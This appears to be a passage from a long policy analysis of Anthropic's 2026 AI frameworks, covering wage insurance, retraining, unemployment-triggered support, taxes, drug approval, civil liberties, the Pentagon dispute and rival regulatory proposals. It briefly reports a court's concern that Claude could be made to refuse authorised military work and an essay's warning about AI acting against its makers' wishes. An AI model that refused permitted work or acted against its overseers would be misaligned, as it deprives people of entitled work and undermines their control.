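Full replacement is more generous but gives the worker no financial reason to look for better pay. A job at $50,000 would cut the supplement by $5,000 and leave total income at $60,000. Under the half-gap version, the same job raises the worker's first-year income by $2,500. With full replacement, employers would also soon realise they could offer less and let the government make up the difference.

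In "Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers" (2024), Benjamin Hyman and colleagues studied the American scheme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. Only people aged 50 or over could claim, so the researchers compared workers just above that age with workers just below it, who should otherwise be similar. Those who could claim spent less time out of work. Savings on unemployment benefits and extra income tax together covered the scheme's cost.

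Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Howard Bloom and colleagues described the Canadian experiment in 2001. Researchers offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they quickly found a full-time job, but the offer had little effect on employment. Germany paid workers over 50 half the difference in take-home pay between their old and new jobs, but few people claimed it and the evaluation found no clear benefit.

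The Canadian result deserves a lot of weight because random selection is a stronger design than an age limit and the offer was more generous than the American one. All this evidence predates modern AI, and the American and German schemes covered only older workers, so a 25-year-old analyst might respond quite differently.

Whether the scheme pays for itself depends on how much sooner people return to work. Suppose the worker in the table would receive $450 a week in unemployment benefits while out of work, and would pay 20% of the new salary in tax, about $173 a week, once employed. Each week of earlier work is then worth $623 to the government, so it recovers the $10,000 if the worker returns about 16 weeks sooner. If the worker would have taken the same job at the same time anyway, the government recovers nothing.

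### Retraining

Politicians of both parties like retraining, and Anthropic recommends grants for courses linked to particular employers. After publishing the framework, Anthropic released a review of the evidence by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, one of its economists. They combined 56 randomised American studies and considered experiments in Europe.

The average effects were small. Offering someone a training place raised the chance of employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The government recovered more than half of its spending through taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even for society as a whole.

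That is respectable for an ordinary social programme, but it would do little to reduce mass unemployment. Offering training places to a million people would cost $13 billion, and only 20,000 to 30,000 more of them would find work as a result. That is about $430,000 to $650,000 for each additional person employed. The result could be worse in a slump, because trainees would compete for the same few vacancies.

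The framework presents "sector programs", which train people with employers in a growing industry and place them directly into jobs, as more promising. Anthropic's review found that a few of these had effects several times larger than average, but attempts to copy them often failed. The authors conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. They recommend expanding one of the best programmes quickly and measuring the results. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a review that weakens one of its own proposals.

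### Help at 10% unemployment

At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be looking for work, compared with a little over 7 million in June 2026. Anthropic would rely mainly on unemployment insurance, which already exists and can expand quickly. Regular benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states. A federal programme from 1970 extends them when unemployment is high, but it can start late and varies between states, so Congress has had to pass emergency extensions in recessions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic and the same in every state.

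Anthropic cites research on the recession after 2008 and on the pandemic to answer the common objection that longer benefits discourage people from looking for work. The research found that extensions had little such effect and helped families keep up essential spending. But jobs came back after both slumps, and if demand for labour stays low this time, the government would have to keep renewing the benefit.

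People who had used up their insurance would receive a monthly basic-needs payment, as would new job seekers who could not find work after a documented search. Those who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as nursing, teaching and elder care, would get more.

The framework's boldest proposal at this level is to slow the displacement of workers. Anthropic says it would support "government regulations and incentives at the firm level" to manage the pace, as long as they applied to every company, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. The framework's wording covers only how quickly companies use AI to replace staff, though Windfall Trust describes it as conditional support for slower AI development. Limiting development for safety reasons is a separate idea, which Amodei took up in September.

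Anthropic does not say what such rules would contain, but states have passed or proposed some. In 2025, Illinois passed laws against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Brookings calls such laws "brakes" and sees their main value as buying time. New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers or denying those companies subsidies. Brookings calls these measures "steers" because they aim to influence employers' choices. Under both approaches, however, customers have to wait for cheaper services, and companies in other states or countries can automate first.

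### Lasting support and new taxes

If unemployment rises above historical peaks and stays there, the framework would replace temporary help with lasting income support. Unemployment benefits would last longer and gradually move towards the same amount for everyone. Anthropic argues that paying people in proportion to their old salary becomes hard to justify when they have been out of work for years.

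In this scenario, tax revenue would shrink as a share of the economy just as far more people needed support, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. For example, if an economy has an output of 100, and workers receive 60 and pay 25% in tax while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15%, the government collects 15 + 6 = 21. If AI raises output to 150 and workers still receive 60, the government collects 15 + 13.5 = 28.5. Its revenue rises by 36% but falls from 21% to 19% of the economy.

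Anthropic therefore lists possible new sources of revenue:

| Tax | What it would apply to | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capital gains tax | Profits from selling shares and other assets | Owners can postpone it by not selling |
| Broad consumption tax | Most spending | People living on benefits pay it too |
| Levy on AI use | Tokens, computing power or AI revenue | It discourages useful AI as well as job cuts |
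| Digital dividend | The digital sector, with the proceeds paid to the public | Almost every company is now partly digital |

The money could pay for a universal basic income, a public fund that invests in AI, schemes that give workers shares in AI companies, or much larger capital accounts. Anthropic endorses none of these taxes or payments and writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this tier. Huamani's headline that Anthropic had proposed taxing itself is therefore an overstatement, although the company says it is willing to pay its fair share.

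In the essay, Amodei thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary for a large part of the workforce if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggests financing a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and expects fast growth to provide the tax base.

### What a basic income would cost

Neither document gives an amount. At $1,000 a month for each of about 270 million American adults, the yearly cost would be

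270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion

The payments would equal 62% of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year. Yet $12,000 is below the official poverty line for a person living alone.

A tax on AI companies could not pay for this at their present size. A 10% tax on Anthropic's revenue, at the rate it reported in May, would raise $4.7 billion, enough for about 390,000 people. Growth would help, but in the example above, a 50% increase in output raised revenue by only 36%. Congress would need higher taxes on capital or consumption, or a much larger increase in output.

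The net cost would be lower than $3.24 trillion, because the government could recover the payment from people with good incomes through higher taxes. It could instead pay only people without work. At 25% unemployment, about 42 million people would qualify, and $12,000 each would cost roughly $510 billion, a tenth of federal revenue. Officials would have to check who was out of work, and recipients who took a job would lose the payment. Anthropic recognises the trade-off between simple payments to everyone and targeted ones that are harder to run.

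Anthropic's research does not establish how much growth to expect. In September the company published three scenarios for the economy in 2030. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the underlying model calculates how much the economy could produce, but not whether anyone could afford to buy it. If millions of people lose their wages, they spend less, and other businesses suffer. This strengthens the case for income support, which keeps up spending, but makes it riskier to assume that growth will fund that support.

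### Unemployment as the trigger

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as its main signal because governments publish it regularly and people understand it. The company also argues that in a booming economy, high unemployment is the strongest sign that many people are missing out. The rate is

unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)

where "unemployed" covers only people who are available for work and have recently looked for it. Take 1,000 people who are working or looking for work, 50 of them unemployed, so the rate is 5%. AI then eliminates 50 jobs. If everyone who loses a job keeps looking, the rate is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%, and the second tier begins. If all 50 give up, it is 50 ÷ 950, or 5.3%, and the country stays in the first tier with exactly as many jobs lost.

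Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on the economics of AI, makes this criticism and calls unemployment a "lagged lower bound" on the number of people affected. It would rather track hiring and the share of people in the labour force. It also says a focus on hiring would lead policymakers to think less about using tax credits to protect existing staff.

Wages could also fall without any rise in unemployment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on what people do with Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Low earners lost the most, and top earners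 showed no significant effect. That is surprising for a technology used so much in professional work, so other changes in the economy may explain part of the result. If the finding holds up, a trigger based on unemployment would not detect any of this loss.

The 10% unemployment threshold for the second tier is also high. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that AI could eliminate a fifth of white-collar jobs over four years, a figure from Anthropic's September scenarios. By the Burning Glass count of 31.9 million white-collar jobs, that is 6.4 million. If all of those workers stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by less than four points, to about 8%. That would not trigger the second tier unless the lost spending also put other people out of work.

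It is also unclear when the third tier would begin. Monthly unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, and economists put it at around 25% in 1933. With either figure as the threshold, unemployment could stay at 12% for a decade and the country would remain in the tier meant for recessions. The rate also does not show why people are out of work. It hit 10% in 2009, long before modern AI, because of a financial crisis. Anthropic stresses that a temporary shock and a permanent fall in the demand for labour need different policies, but the unemployment rate could be the same in both.

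Anthropic accepts some of this and tells governments to also watch wages, underemployment, participation in the labour force and labour's share of national income, but it doesn't set a level at which any of them would trigger help. Congress could add the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. This share falls when people stop looking for work and doesn't change much as the population ages. It would still miss most new graduates, who need a separate measure.

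### What Anthropic is paying for

Anthropic pledged $350 million in June, of which $200 million goes to its Economic Futures Research Fund for large trials and evaluations of promising policies. The other $150 million funds a national fellowship for people early in their careers, who will help communities across the country benefit from AI, according to the company's summary page. None of the money replaces lost wages, and the total is less than three days of Anthropic's revenue in May.

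Research may still be the best use of $200 million, because a good trial of wage insurance or a sector programme could improve how governments spend billions. At $13,000 a place, the same money would train about 15,000 people, and the review suggests that only 300 to 460 of them would have a job because of the training. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) names five priorities, beginning with how AI affects workers inside companies and how to help people through job changes.

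In October, Anthropic announced a much larger commitment in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It would put 5% of its shares, worth about $48 billion at the May valuation, into a new fund if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. Anthropic gives AI's effect on workers as one example of what the fund might address, and mentions possible direct payments to particular groups of people.

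### Who should pay, and for what

Windfall Trust objected that under the framework, the government would pay to "clean up the mess" of automation while Anthropic put off taxes on AI use. It wrote that giving the public shares when the company listed on the stock market would show whether the framework was a real commitment or "cheap talk", and noted that Anthropic had not promised to do this.

Anthropic's earlier work supports the complaint about timing. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), the company's list of ideas from outside experts, placed taxes on tokens and computing power in its middle scenario, in which many workers face lower wages or lose their jobs. The June framework mentions such taxes only for unemployment above historical peaks. Anthropic did not adopt the taxes as policy in either document, but under the June framework they would start later.

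The October fund partly meets the demand for shares, although Anthropic did not present it as a reply to critics. But the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which decides who benefits. A worker who loses a job would have no right to any of the money. A tax would let Congress decide who benefits, and would also apply to less generous AI companies.

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, objects to relying on cash payments at all. According to Irwin and Brown, he argues that governments should aim for full employment and use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. He says workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for staff. Anthropic proposes public spending on similar jobs, but mainly for the third tier. The country already lacks nurses and teachers, so there is little reason to wait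 for record unemployment before hiring more.

Amodei agrees that income is not enough and considers meaning and purpose "ultimately more important". He doubts that policy can supply them directly and expects people to find them in other ways, as they still do in chess even though computers play it better. Unlike most chess players, however, someone who loses a career at 50 has not chosen their situation.

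Other economists doubt that mass unemployment is coming but want some of the same reforms. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, an economist named Edwards rejects the idea that displaced Americans will never work again. She still wants to overhaul unemployment insurance and help people move to places with jobs because the country already fails many unemployed people, a reason that applies even if Amodei is wrong about AI.

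The framework has no proposal to give workers more power over how their employers use AI. Brookings points out that fewer than 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that the jobs most exposed to AI are among the least unionised. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 by striking, but most office workers can't realistically do the same. Anthropic says it will consult workers and unions about its proposals, but under the current framework, managers would still decide whether AI helps their staff or replaces them.

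## Drug approval, civil liberties and foreign policy

Amodei worries more that regulators will slow down the technologies AI improves, such as drugs and energy, than that they will miss dangers in them. He takes the opposite view of AI itself.

### Faster drug approval

Amodei expects AI to produce many more candidate drugs, including some for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. A candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory system, partly because regulators assume it may well not work or may be unsafe. He thinks the system will become backlogged if far more candidates arrive and each needs the same tests.

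Faster drug discovery would be of limited help to patients unless testing and approval also sped up. If discovery takes four years and testing and approval take 7.5, making discovery ten times as fast cuts the total by less than a third, from 11.5 years to 7.9.

More effective drugs would shorten some trials without any change in the rules. In a standard trial that compares two groups,

patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

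where d is the drug's average effect divided by the natural variation between patients. A drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and one with twice the effect needs only 100. But small trials are worse at finding side effects. A reaction that affects one patient in 100 has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all among 100 patients, compared with 2% among 400.

Amodei wants regulators to start setting standards for AI methods now, so that companies can use the methods as soon as they work:

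| AI method | What it would reduce |
|---|---|
| Modelling how a drug moves through the body and acts on it | Early experiments |
| Predicting toxicity | Safety tests on several animal species |
| Choosing doses more accurately | Trials of many different doses |
| Synthetic control arms, which stand in for some untreated patients | The number of people a trial must recruit |
| Surrogate endpoints, early signs that predict a later outcome | Years of waiting for the outcome itself |

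He also suggests "more radical and flexible" forms of accelerated approval, but doesn't describe any.

Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, object that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug helps patients. They argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) that regulators should ask what uncertainty each test resolves. Laboratory analysis can often show that a near copy of an existing biological drug works like the original, so another trial of its effectiveness may add little. But a drug that attacks Alzheimer's disease in a new way needs a clinical trial, even if a model gives it a high chance of working.

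Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* adds that developers train most of their AI systems on laboratory and animal data, which represent human biology imperfectly. For many chronic diseases, it also takes years to learn whether a treatment has worked.

Surrogate endpoints are meant to avoid that wait. Since 1992 the FDA has given some drugs accelerated approval on evidence such as a shrinking tumour, and has required later trials to confirm the benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that cancer drugs approved this way added about 76,000 years of life in total among the roughly 179,000 Medicare patients who received them. Three approvals accounted for more than two-thirds of those years. Only 45% of the patients got a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and another 17% got one for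 a use that later lost its approval.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found a significant effect on survival in only 34 of 102 confirmatory trials. Early approval therefore saved lives, but a promising early sign was often wrong or unimportant. AI might find better signs, but researchers would still have to check them against patients' eventual outcomes, which takes the time that early signs are supposed to save.

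### What the FDA did in 2026

The FDA was already loosening some requirements before the essay. In February its leaders announced that one main clinical trial would normally be enough for approval. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior officials were concerned about how the agency had developed the policy. The FDA also issued draft guidance that month on individualised therapies for rare diseases, based on a "plausible mechanism", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

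The one-trial policy matters more if AI multiplies the number of drug candidates. With the usual statistical threshold, about 25 of every 1,000 useless drugs would appear to work in a single trial by chance, but fewer than one would do so in both of two trials. The FDA will also ask for confirmatory evidence, so how many useless drugs are approved depends on how strong the FDA requires that evidence to be.

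Progress on AI evidence itself was slower. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists ten principles that the agency published with its European counterpart in January 2026. The FDA's more detailed guidance on when AI results can support a decision dates from January 2025 and was still a draft in mid-2026.

In April the FDA asked for comments on a pilot that would use AI to help choose doses, monitor safety and check endpoints in early trials (*AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*, FDA, 2026). By July, companies and academics were asking what the pilot was for and how the FDA would measure its success (*FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, Al-Faruque, 2026).

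The closest match to Amodei's list is a September FDA rule, which made clear that companies can use computer models and other non-animal methods, where appropriate, to test a drug's safety before giving it to people. The rule did not lower the standard of evidence. In June the agency took a simpler step that may save as much time. It clarified what manufacturing data companies need before a first human trial, because some had been submitting too much. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that the clarification could save companies 6 to 12 months.

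The FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer both left in 2026. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported that it was unclear who was in charge of the agency's AI strategy. The acting commissioner said AI remained a priority.

### Stricter rules for AI, looser rules for drugs

Amodei's requests for stricter AI rules and looser drug rules are easier to reconcile than they look. In June 2026 no US law required approval for an AI model, while a drug needed years of testing, so his proposals would bring the two closer together. A bad drug also mainly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas an engineered virus would harm people who had never used the AI model that helped design it.

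Amodei's attitude to evidence is harder to defend, because he wants outsiders to check what AI companies claim about their models but warns drug regulators against "excessive skepticism" about AI-designed treatments. One company's AI might both design a drug and produce the evidence that it is safe. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it has promoted a model as a way to design drugs ten times faster. Amodei does say that regulators should adopt the new methods only once they work. His position would be more consistent if he also required independent tests of those methods, as he does for frontier models.

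### Biological and cyber defences

Faster approval could also help in a pandemic. In the second part of its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic recommends agreeing on clinical trial protocols in advance and building factories that can switch quickly to making a new vaccine. It also wants more research on antivirals that work against many viruses, so that doctors have a treatment to use before anyone has identified a new virus.

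Other measures would make an attack harder to carry out or easier to notice. The government would extend enforceable laboratory safety rules to privately funded research and vet people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. Surveillance systems would look for any unusual pathogen, not only known diseases. Cleaner indoor air in hospitals, schools and transport hubs would slow the spread of an airborne disease.

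On cybersecurity, Anthropic wants binding schedules for installing software fixes in critical infrastructure. It also proposes sending engineers to operators that cannot afford their own, such as water utilities and school districts, and stockpiling control equipment for power grids and water systems because replacements are slow to arrive. AI developers would get legal protection for sharing information about threats with each other, including exemptions from competition law when the threats relate to biological and similar weapons.

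Rapid fixes can also cause failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Anthropic partly accounts for this risk by adjusting the schedules to each industry and funding better ways to test fixes.

These defences would also help against natural outbreaks and ordinary hackers, so they are worth having even if Amodei is wrong about how fast AI will advance. But many will come too late if he is right, since Anthropic says the most important ones take years to build and he expects powerful AI in one or two years. The framework gives no costs and does not rank the measures, so Congress would have to decide what to build first.

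### Limits on state power

A government that wants to use force unlawfully against its own people needs soldiers or police who will obey. Amodei fears that an army of autonomous drones would remove this check. AI could also infer intimate details about every citizen from data that no agency has enough staff to read. He makes four proposals:

| Proposal | Present American law |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons must answer to courts, legislation and senior commanders | A Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it |
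| A ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the country | The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the military for law enforcement, with exceptions, and does not cover the police |
| An end to government purchases of Americans' data for bulk surveillance | Since 2018 police have generally needed a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar data from brokers |
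| A right to AI as capable as the government's for anyone facing adverse government action | The state must provide a lawyer for poor defendants in serious criminal cases, but not in most civil cases |

For the first, Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal panel an "off switch", training the weapons to respond to legitimate authority, or both. An off switch would be most useful against an attempted coup lasting days, because a judge could not review decisions that a drone makes in seconds. An enemy might also find a way to use the switch. If a president and a court gave conflicting orders, a weapon's training would affect which one it obeyed, so the company that trained it would have influenced the outcome.

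The data proposal has come closest to becoming law. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. Police argue that bought data help them find suspects quickly. A ban on government purchases would still let brokers sell the data to private companies and, through them, possibly to foreign governments. Limits on what brokers may collect would protect people better, but would face opposition from a much larger industry.

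The right to equal AI has a partial precedent. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that a state must give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist when the defendant's sanity is a major issue at trial. Amodei's proposed right is much broader, since it would also cover companies and regulatory disputes. The right also conflicts with restrictions on dangerous models. If prosecutors used an unrestricted hacking model to investigate someone, the suspect could demand the same model. The government could avoid this by using a weaker model. But the right would not help people while an agency uses its best AI to choose whom to investigate, because no action against them has begun.

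### The dispute with the Pentagon

Two of these subjects were also central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

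The company challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached different conclusions. In August a federal judge in California called the designation under one law "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorised work.

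That fear is the best argument against leaving such limits to a company. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but not Anthropic's management. Amodei's June proposals would partly address this by putting the limits in law. If Congress banned a use, "all lawful purposes" would no longer include it, and no supplier would need to insist on a special clause.

The essay is also less restrictive than the assurances Anthropic sought. Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies and would ban only their domestic use. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic objected to using current models in such weapons, not to the weapons themselves.

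Amodei adds that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust entirely to either governments or companies. As an example of a check on companies, he cites Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He wants the industry to explore stronger mechanisms but does not name one.

### A coalition of democracies

Amodei compares a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition to build AI together. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines with each other but deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend each other and recognise each other's drug tests more easily. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and each member would keep authority over its own affairs.

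The plan depends on cooperation because no single country controls the supply chain. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and a Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. If one of these governments allowed sales that the others had banned, the ban would lose much of its effect.

Amodei calls two American bills "a good first step". The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt limits on chipmaking equipment similar to America's, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved OVERWATCH in January 2026. Both bills were pending when he wrote, and each will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

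Amodei credits existing export controls with much of the American lead. Critics can point to Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came close to the best American ones in July. Controls also weaken over time as training requires less compute, and the framework's compute threshold would weaken for the same reason. At the same assumed rate of improvement, a country with a tenth of America's compute could match today's best American model in about two years. Distillation, smuggled chips and computers rented abroad can shorten that time. Amodei thinks the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

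Chip controls may do more to limit how much AI a country can use than how good its models are. A country with a tenth of the chips needed to run 100 million copies of a model could run only about 10 million. This is a better argument for controls than the size of the lead, because Amodei's "country of geniuses" gets much of its power from the number of copies running.

But controls could also provoke a race. If the Chinese government believed his comparison with Marines and swordsmen, it would have strong reasons to build its own chip industry, steal American models and put speed before safety. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as democracies walling themselves off from autocracies.

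The history of the Cold War is more encouraging than that description implies. Western countries jointly restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963 and missiles in 1972. However, they could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and nobody has an equally reliable way to check how a country trains its AI.

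The conditions for joining the coalition are another obstacle. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like Amodei's four proposals on civil liberties. The United States would not yet qualify, because its agencies can still buy bulk data. China could not gain access to chips just by making its AI safer, because its government would also have to change how it rules.

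A safety agreement with China would therefore have to be separate from the coalition, and in September Amodei proposed seeking one. It could start by requiring DNA manufacturers in both countries to screen their orders. This would make each country safer from terrorists, and neither would have to share chips or slow its AI research.

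## How rivals, critics and the press responded

News reports on the June essay led with the proposed government power to block AI models and gave less space to drug approval, civil liberties and foreign policy. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, said the essay contained some of Amodei's strongest calls yet for stricter regulation. The Decoder gave the fullest summary of the two frameworks, including the company size at which the rules apply.

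Several reports made the plan sound more definite than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic's Amodei calls for workers' rights over AI* reported that Amodei wanted "a new US regulatory body", but neither he nor Anthropic asked for a new one. Semafor also reported him warning that AI could produce "biological or autonomous weapons" that might threaten humanity. The essay warned of biological weapons and "autonomous misbehavior", which means AI acting against its makers' wishes, so Semafor changed a warning about loss of control into one about military hardware.

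SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026) reported that any model above the compute threshold would face an independent investigation before launch, but the framework requires only regular reviews. SiliconANGLE and The Decoder also left out that Anthropic presented the power to block as a set of options, the mildest of which was a fine.

Amodei gave an interview on the day he published the essay. In ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), he said the government should be able to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way", which fits the framework better than most headlines did. The article also said Anthropic had developed Mythos to find software flaws, but according to the company, that skill was a by-product of general training.

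### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed

OpenAI's June blueprint would require a government evaluation before release but would not let the government stop the release. The Commerce Department's testing centre could only recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response.

Khan thinks this works for most risks but not for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo one. She also criticises the rule that lets a developer go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. If the centre could finish six evaluations a year and developers submitted ten models, four would go on sale without a completed evaluation, and that number would grow as submissions rose. Khan suggests giving an overloaded centre a limited extension instead.

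The blueprint's oversight is stronger between releases. Certified outside assessors would periodically examine the largest developers, including the models they use only internally and their progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would copy the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois acts into federal law and then override the state laws. Khan warns that if Congress did this before the federal tests existed, the state rules would disappear without a working replacement.

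The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published plans under their own names that summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares these plans with Amodei's and concludes that all three men want outsiders to test frontier models but disagree about whether the government should have the final say.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The firms FINRA regulates pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. By law, most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. Hassabis's version would start with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model.

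His plan drew praise from Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", although it would begin with much weaker powers than Amodei had asked for. Making it mandatory could raise a constitutional problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the commission had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot hold that power unsupervised. An AI standards body that kept models off the market might therefore need a government agency to confirm its decisions, which would bring the plan closer to Amodei's design.

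Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and later built a bomb. Altman's forum would have more leverage, because countries and companies that failed to meet its standards could lose access to frontier models and markets. This threat would work best on countries without frontier AI of their own and least well on China.

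| Plan | Who tests or certifies | Who decides on release | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators, perhaps joined later by a government body | The developer, unless the Agency or a court steps in | Yes for testing; lawmakers choose how strong the blocking power is |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The Commerce Department's centre, plus certified assessors between releases | The developer | Evaluation is mandatory, but its result is not binding |
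| Altman's forum | An international body led by the United States | The forum can withhold certification | Through loss of access to models and markets |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | The developer at first, possibly the body later | Not at first |

In its comparison, Axios wrongly says that Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release "from Day 1". His essay sets no such timetable, and Anthropic's framework suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version.

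Others questioned whether release is the right moment to test. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, warned that pressure to move quickly could lead to rushed approvals before release. Developers' staff could also misuse an unreleased model, or an adversary could obtain it. She favoured regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter. Of the four plans, Anthropic's comes closest to this, with reviews every six months.

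### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios predicted on the first day that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, did so within hours. He told SiliconANGLE that the essay had "the foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market", though he admitted this would be hard to prove. He also suggested that Amodei had used his personal blog to protect Anthropic from a backlash, which is unlikely, since the company published two frameworks under its own name the same day. A later Washington Examiner opinion article, *Anthropic Armageddon*, argued that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

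The idea behind the charge is an old one. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs most on small firms:

burden = fixed cost of compliance ÷ revenue

If evaluators, lawyers and extra security cost each covered developer $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but only 0.04% for Anthropic at the revenue it reported in May. Anthropic also already publishes system cards and risk reports and works with METR, so a law would mainly force its competitors to spend more. Even a modest advantage would be valuable to a company about to sell shares. Khan's criticism of OpenAI's blueprint applies here too, because a start-up would face the new costs just as it was trying to join the leaders.

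Amodei answered the charge in August, after the investor Gavin Baker and David Sacks criticised him on a podcast. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing, and said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models".

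The exemption is a good answer to concerns about small start-ups, which would have no compliance costs under the June framework. It is a weaker answer for a challenger that has just passed the exemption threshold, or for an established rival with fewer safety staff. The proposal would also bind Anthropic itself, and a power to block models most threatens the companies that release the most capable ones. If Anthropic had wanted only to burden its rivals, OpenAI's design would have been safer for it, because the government could never have used that design to stop a Claude model.

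Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, mostly sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food safety rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than building a frontier model. Large airliners are a closer comparison, since two manufacturers dominate the market. That is probably mostly because airliners cost so much to design, though certification adds to a newcomer's costs.

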